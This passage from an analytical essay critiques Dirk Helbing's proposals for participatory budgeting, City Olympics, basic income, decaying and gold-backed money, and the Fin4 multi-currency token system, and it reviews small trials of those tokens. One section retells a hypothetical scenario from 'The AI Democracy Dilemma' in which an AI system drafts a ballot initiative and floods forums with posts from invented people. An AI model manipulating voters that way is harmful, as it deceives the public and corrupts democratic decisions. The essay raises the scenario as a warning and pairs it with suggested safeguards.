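In *participatory budgeting*, residents decide how to spend part of a city's money. It suits Helbing's programme because it is local and concrete. But the result depends heavily on how the city counts the votes, and Hänggli and colleagues worry that under majority rule the same people will repeatedly lose.

Voters could rank the projects or spread points over them. If they simply tick a set number of projects, they have no reason to think about cost, and an expensive project can push out several cheaper ones that together would have done more good. In *knapsack voting*, each voter must therefore choose projects whose total cost fits within the budget.

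Another solution is the *method of equal shares*, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. For example, 60 people in the north of a town and 40 in the south might vote on a budget of 10,000 francs. Each side has ten projects that cost 1,000 francs each, and everybody votes for their own side's projects. If the projects with the most votes win, the north gets all ten of its projects. With equal shares, each voter controls 100 francs, so the north can afford six projects and the south four.

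The Swiss city of Aarau used this method in 2023, when residents voted on how to spend 50,000 francs. That is a sensible place to start, but it is very little money for a city, and residents who can agree on benches and street parties may still be unable to agree on taxes. When projects are small and separate, everyone can get something, but a single large project such as a motorway can't be divided in proportion to the votes.

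### City Olympics

Helbing also proposes tackling global problems through "City Olympics". Every two years, cities would compete to develop the best solutions, for instance to climate change, and to involve the most citizens in things like insulating houses and investing in renewable energy. In the years between, they would share what worked so that other cities could copy it. He hopes that people who dislike regulations will enjoy the contest.

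Sharing is the best part of this plan, because a city can try something that would be too risky for a whole country. But the judges would need a way to score the cities, which brings back the problem of the goal function. Awarding medals by discipline would help. Rich cities would also start with an advantage unless the judges rewarded improvement. And winning a medal for clean air would not give a mayor the power to change national fuel taxes or close a power station in the next state.

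Helbing would add councils of directly elected regional representatives, who would work on global problems alongside national governments. Whichever side reached an agreement first, that agreement would be put into practice. This seems unwise to me, since it rewards a quick deal over a good one, and it is unclear why a government that had rejected the deal would carry it out. To prevent corruption, he also wants the regions' global representatives to rotate every few months or have a narrow mandate. If they rotated that quickly, the permanent staff would probably end up in charge.

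### AI and the question of who takes part

AI has already made it easier to read what citizens write, which is one part of Helbing's programme. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a study, conducted with the OECD, of 50 cases from 22 countries. Governments and civic groups mostly use AI to sort and summarise contributions, to translate, and to answer questions through chatbots. In Cambridge, UK, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a 2024 public consultation. This saves money, but we can't infer from it whether the council listened any better. Bertelsmann Stiftung also warns of biased data, new forms of digital exclusion and dependence on companies that keep their software secret.

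AI can write contributions as well as read them. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system paid for by unknown backers drafts a popular initiative for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants. The system organises signature collection within days and fills online forums with posts from invented mothers and retired soldiers. The initiative passes with 58% of the vote. Researchers have so far found little AI persuasion outside experiments, but much of the plot does not depend on AI being especially persuasive. Drafting a law and collecting signatures used to take activists years, and that effort kept many bad initiatives off the ballot.

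Altman recommends watermarks for AI content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of algorithms. A few hundred fake accounts could create a false consensus on Helbing's platforms or win a small budget vote, so the city would also have to check that every participant is a real resident, while keeping the votes anonymous.

Even without fake participants, most people don't take part. When the Finnish innovation agency Sitra used Polis for a national consultation in 2024, more than 18,000 people participated, which is a lot for an online debate but only about 0.3% of the population. Hänggli and colleagues accept that people have limited time and interest, and suggest asking them mainly when an issue is stuck, urgent or uncertain, or when citizens themselves want to get involved.

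It matters who these few people are. Hänggli and colleagues cite research finding that poor people's views have little or no influence on social spending. A platform could make this worse if its users are mostly educated people with free evenings and a good internet connection. Helbing, Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge in *Democracy by Design* (2023) that it is hard to give everyone an equal opportunity to participate online. A city could draw some participants by lot and pay them for their time, which would produce a much fairer sample than an open website. Everyone else would then have to trust a small group they did not elect.

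## How would its economy and its system of several currencies work?

Helbing's economic programme would give citizens the free time and money they need to take part in politics. He calls it *democratic capitalism*, a package of tax, money, income and company reforms meant to bring markets under democratic values. He explains it in the draft of Chapter 13, which he posted on 2 July 2020. The most unusual part is a system of several currencies, for which his group at ETH Zurich wrote working software.

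### Basic income and the investment premium

Helbing expects robots and AI to take over much of today's work. He thinks it unfair to tax people's income heavily while leaving robots untaxed, and he fears that social insurance will break down when too few workers are left to pay for it. He would therefore replace income tax and give everyone a basic income that covers only basic needs such as food and shelter. People who want a comfortable life would still need a job. In his view, businesses would keep their customers, workers would have time to retrain, and politicians would have less unrest to fear.

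Everyone would also get an *investment premium*, a regular sum they could spend only on funding projects. Residents might propose a playground or a repair workshop, and projects that attracted enough money would go ahead. The people who run a project could earn something from it.

Unlike participatory budgeting, this needs no vote, so a minority can fund what it wants without persuading anyone else. If each of the 5,000 residents of a district receives 100 francs a month, 300 of them can raise 30,000 francs in a month for a playground that the other 4,700 don't care about.

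Helbing thinks such crowdfunding could one day pay for a sports arena or a new drug. The arena is easier to imagine, because most donors cannot judge whether a molecule is promising. Two friends could also cheat by funding each other's fake community gardens every month and living on the money, so somebody would have to check that funded projects were real.

### Who pays?

In the draft, the money comes from a flat value added tax, fees on financial transactions, an inheritance tax and, if necessary, a flat tax on company revenues. Helbing would also consider taxing the storage and transfer of information. He gives no rates and no total.

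As an invented example, suppose the average person spends 4,000 francs a month before tax. A 25% VAT would raise just enough to give everyone a monthly basic income of 1,000 francs. Someone who spends 2,000 francs would pay 500 in tax and gain 500 overall, while someone who spends 8,000 would pay 2,000 and lose 1,000. This policy is possible, but schools, hospitals and the investment premium would need additional funding. Helbing nevertheless expects taxes to fall dramatically, partly because he assumes that governments will no longer pay interest on their debts or spend much on defence.

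The tax on revenue seems badly chosen. A supermarket that makes 2 francs of profit on sales of 100 would lose half its profit to a 1% tax. A software company that makes 30 francs on the same sales would lose only a thirtieth, although Helbing is probably more worried about businesses of that kind.

Three years earlier, in The Globalist's *Part IV* (2017), Helbing had proposed funding the premium by creating money instead of through taxes, with a negative interest rate to limit the amount in circulation. A negative interest rate is itself a tax on everyone who holds money, so both plans rely on a tax, paid by savers in the 2017 plan and mostly by shoppers in the 2020 plan.

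### Money that loses value

The draft keeps the older idea as a fallback in case taxes don't raise enough money. The state would time-stamp its money, which would be worth the most on the day it was issued and then lose value exponentially. The state would replace the lost value with new money, which it would pay out as basic income and investment premiums.

Suppose each person receives 1,000 francs a month and all balances shrink by 5% a month. If *S* is the amount of money per person just after a payment, then a month later it is

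0.95*S* + 1,000.

The amount stops changing when 5% of *S* equals 1,000, which happens at *S* = 20,000. It grows below that level, because less than 1,000 fades each month, and shrinks above it. Starting from nothing, it would reach about 9,200 francs per person after one year and 14,200 after two.

So the state can hand out new money forever without the total growing forever, but people with more than 20,000 francs lose more than they receive. A person with 200,000 francs loses 10,000 and receives 1,000, one with 20,000 breaks even, and one with 2,000 loses 100 and receives 1,000. Money left in an account would lose 46% of its value in a year, so people with savings would quickly buy houses, shares or foreign currency. Somebody always has to hold the ageing money, but nobody would want to hold it for long, so everyone would hurry to spend it and prices would probably rise. The 1,000 francs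 would then buy less than the planners had intended.

Helbing also demands that all money be gold-backed. In a footnote to an essay in *Finance 4.0* (Dapp, Helbing and Klauser, 2021), he presents the ageing of money as a way to make a gold standard more flexible.

The state could keep the money fully backed by storing gold worth 20,000 francs per person and reusing the gold behind money that had faded away to back new money. But gold backing usually lets people exchange their money for gold, which doesn't fade, so everybody would want to make the exchange on payday. If they all did, the vault would be empty within 20 months. The state would have to refuse the exchange or charge a storage fee as high as the loss on the money. The gold would then only limit how much money the state can issue, which a law could do as well.

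Some of Helbing's reasons for replacing today's money are weak. He claims that some central banks are partly private and that a few individuals therefore get incredible amounts of money whenever their country borrows, but he names none of them and gives no figures. He also claims that oil backs the dollar, so that creating dollars means producing more oil. This fits poorly with his own account of recent events, in which central banks created "insane amounts of money" and oil prices then fell below zero. His proposals don't depend on either claim.

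### Company boards

Helbing wants company boards to include workers, suppliers, customers and local residents as well as owners and managers. Other members would speak for the environment and ethics. If a factory planned to discharge waste into a river, its board would hear from the people downstream before deciding.

Helbing reports that Caterpillar, the construction machinery maker, tried this approach and that customer satisfaction, local approval and revenues all rose. But he gives no numbers, and revenues can rise for many reasons. A company that consults outsiders voluntarily can also stop when they become inconvenient. Helbing would like every company to do it, perhaps by law, but he doesn't say how many votes each group would have. This matters because owners can ignore one resident on a board of ten, but investors may invest elsewhere if outsiders have the majority.

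He also suggests tax discounts for companies that serve society's goals. The best third would get a large discount, the next third a moderate one and the last third none. This is much milder than China's company score, which he says would let the government close low-scoring firms. However, someone would have to combine jobs, emissions and culture into one ranking, which is the single goal function Helbing objects to elsewhere. A third of companies would also get no discount even if all of them improved.

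### From a tree to a token

Helbing's *socio-ecological finance system*, also called Finance 4.0 or Fin4, would have several currencies, each created by measuring a social or environmental effect. He compares it to the human body, which needs water, proteins and vitamins, and cannot replace missing vitamins with more water. With only one kind of money, a company can make up for any amount of noise by earning more. Helbing would keep the currencies in separate accounts and make it costly to convert one into another.

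In *Part V* (2017), published in The Globalist, Helbing expected sensors in phones and everyday objects to measure noise, carbon dioxide and waste cheaply. Citizens would help set a price for each effect, and these prices would replace many regulations.

Suppose a town wants more trees. Anna, a resident, opens Fin4 and creates a token, a unit of digital currency, called TREE. She decides what people must do to earn one, how many they get per tree and how they must prove they did it. The software offers 14 kinds of check, according to the conference paper *Finance 4.0* (Ballandies, Dapp and colleagues, 2021), which shares its short title with the book. Anna asks for a photo, the phone's location and confirmation by another user.

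Ben plants an oak and submits his claim. A neighbour looks at the tree and confirms the claim. A program then puts a new TREE into Ben's account and records this on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers so that nobody can secretly change it. The photo goes into separate storage, and the blockchain keeps only a reference to it.

Since anyone can invent a token, users also vote on which ones belong on an official list. To vote, they need governance tokens, which they can claim once they have built up enough reputation by taking part.

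Ben can keep his TREE as a trophy or spend it wherever someone accepts it. Dapp and colleagues mention free bicycle maintenance as a possible reward. But the bicycle mechanic has to pay rent, and the landlord may not accept TREE. If the town buys the token back from the mechanic, taxpayers are subsidising trees, and the town could have paid Ben directly. If it doesn't, the mechanic has to find someone else who will accept the token, and measuring a tree doesn't ensure that anyone will.

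### Cheating and privacy

The blockchain protects a record from later changes, but it does not ensure that the record was true to begin with. Ben could photograph somebody else's oak, and the neighbour who confirms it could be his brother. To address this, Dapp and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of proof, letting a third user settle disagreements, and taking reputation away from false witnesses. They would also insert fake claims to catch people who approve everything.

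These measures would stop a lot of crude cheating, but they wouldn't help much when the proof is genuine and the deed is worthless. In one of the book's examples, a hiker earns tokens by photographing a plastic bottle where he found it and again where he threw it away, but he could have brought the bottle with him. Ben's oak could die in its first dry summer, so Anna would do better to pay part of the reward two years later.

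Fin4 also rewards good actions without charging for harmful ones. The designers reason that hardly anyone would voluntarily join a system that gave them a negative balance. They are probably right, but because joining is voluntary, a noisy factory can avoid the system in a way it could not avoid a tax on noise.

Privacy is another difficulty, because users' claims stay permanently on a public record. Users appear under pseudonyms, but a series of tree locations may well reveal where someone lives. Oddly for someone who warns against surveillance capitalism, Helbing went further in the essay on "qualified money" that the book reprints. He proposed traceable electronic money whose value would depend on where it had been, so that money from "blood diamonds" might be worth less than other money. People could still use cash for private purchases such as medicine, but cash would lose value quickly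 enough to make traceable payments more attractive.

### Can several currencies make everyone better off?

Helbing argues that several currencies would turn many deals where one side loses into deals where both gain. He had described the idea in a patent application for digital assistants that would look for such deals and suggest compensation.

Ordinary money is often enough to compensate people for a harm such as noise, without a second currency. Suppose a factory would gain 100 francs from a night shift and the noise would cost a neighbour the equivalent of 60. If the factory pays her 80 francs, both are 20 francs better off. They may need a noise meter to agree on the damage.

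The harder case is a night shift that does more harm than good. Suppose the factory gains 100 francs from it and the neighbour suffers harm worth 150, so no payment in francs can satisfy both. The factory also has 40 TREE tokens, each worth 2 francs to the factory and 4 to the neighbour. If it gives her all 40, it gives up 80 francs' worth and she gains 160, so both are better off than without the night shift.

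| | Factory | Neighbour | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, no compensation | +100 | −150 | −50 |
| Night shift, 40 tokens as compensation | +20 | +10 | +30 |
| No night shift, neighbour buys 40 tokens for 120 francs | +40 | +40 | +80 |

Helbing is right that the tokens make a deal possible, but the night shift still destroys 50 francs of value. The gain comes entirely from moving the tokens to someone who values them more, so the two would do better to trade the tokens and let the neighbour sleep. A high conversion fee could block that trade and make the worse deal look like an improvement.

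A second currency could still help people who are short of cash, or who would feel bribed by money but would accept trees on their street. But these advantages fall far short of the "formula for future prosperity and peace" that Helbing describes.

It would also be hard to keep the currencies apart. Dapp and colleagues admit that they cannot prevent trades outside the system. If people sell TREE for 20 francs and a token for quiet nights for 10, then one tree is worth two quiet nights, and everything is again valued on a single scale. The designers could make tokens non-transferable, but then nobody could use them as compensation.

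The project's publications differ on how separate the currencies should be. The draft proposes limiting conversion between them. Kleineberg and Helbing (2018), in *A "Social Bitcoin" could sustain a democratic digital world*, want conversion to cost little or nothing. Ballandies and colleagues let users swap tokens and plan to back accepted tokens with a stablecoin, a digital coin tied to the value of something else, such as an ordinary currency.

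### What the researchers built

The "Social Bitcoin" exists only as a mathematical model. Kleineberg and Helbing imagine people earning coins by passing on messages through their social networks. Because passing on messages works better for people who use several networks, the coins would give them a reason to keep using the smaller ones.

In the model, two networks compete for users, and the more active one attracts more attention. The coin adds a correction to each network's share of attention:

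ξ × (average activity − the network's own activity),

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) grows with the value of the coin. If 60% of people are active in one network and 20% in the other, the average is 40%. At ξ = 1, the correction adds 0.2 to the small network's share and takes 0.2 from the large one. At ξ = 0.2, it moves only 0.04.

With the weaker correction, a network that has died stays dead even when conditions improve, but with the stronger one, both networks survive and can return to equal size. The authors acknowledge that the coin must be valuable enough, and that the market would determine its price. But the correction assumes the most important point, that coins draw people to the smaller network. The model shows how strong that attraction would have to be, but a test with real users would be needed to show whether it exists.

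Fin4 got further, though Dapp and colleagues call it a concept and a "little demonstrator". In 2021 the software ran on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where the coins needed for transactions are free. The team had no plans to move it to the main network, because of the high costs. It hoped to work with partners such as WWF Romania, which wanted new incentives against poaching.

Ballandies and colleagues report that 50 people at one event tried out 11 tokens, seven of them created by participants. They submitted 139 claims, and the system issued 72 token units. In a second trial, eight members of a non-governmental organisation used tokens designed to help their teams share resources. Five of the eight agreed that the tokens reduced the need for money, but only four trusted that nobody else had access to their tokens. The researchers postponed two field experiments with more than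 50 participants because of the pandemic. The trials show that people can use the software, but they were far too small and short to show whether anyone would plant more trees.

### An experiment with two tokens

The best evidence on how people respond to such tokens comes from Ballandies (2022), in *To incentivize or not*, who used the Fin4 infrastructure for a randomised experiment. For four days, 132 people, nearly all of them students, answered questions for a library that wanted feedback on its services. On the second and third days, they could earn tokens, depending on their group:

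- One group got a money token worth 0.20 francs for each answer.
- One group got a "context" token for adding comments or rating a question. A public leaderboard showed who had the most.
- One group could earn both tokens.
- The control group got no tokens.

The money token led people to answer many more questions, and the context token also increased the number of answers, but by less. People who could earn both tokens did not answer significantly more questions than those who could earn only money. They also added less context than those who could earn only the context token, and by the third day they added no more than the money-only group.

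The quality of the answers also fell. Ballandies measured accuracy by repeating questions and checking whether people gave the same answer. Both groups that earned the money token were less consistent than the control group. On the fourth day, when nobody earned tokens, people who had earned only money added less context than people who had never earned anything. Ballandies concludes that the payment had crowded out their own motivation to help. Some of the inconsistency may have a simpler cause, since people who rush through 150 questions get tired or careless, but the library would get more answers of lower quality either way.

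The result for context is less certain than the result for the number of answers, because the context group was already adding more context than the money group on the first day, before anyone had received a token. Answering a library's questions for four days is also quite different from recycling or caring for trees for years.

Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that each currency can control one goal. Helbing wants several currencies because an economy has many goals, but the two tokens in the experiment interfered with each other. A town with tokens for trees, noise, litter and health would have six pairs that could interfere. Ballandies recommends first checking whether a token could crowd out people's own motivation, and only then building the system step by step in one place.
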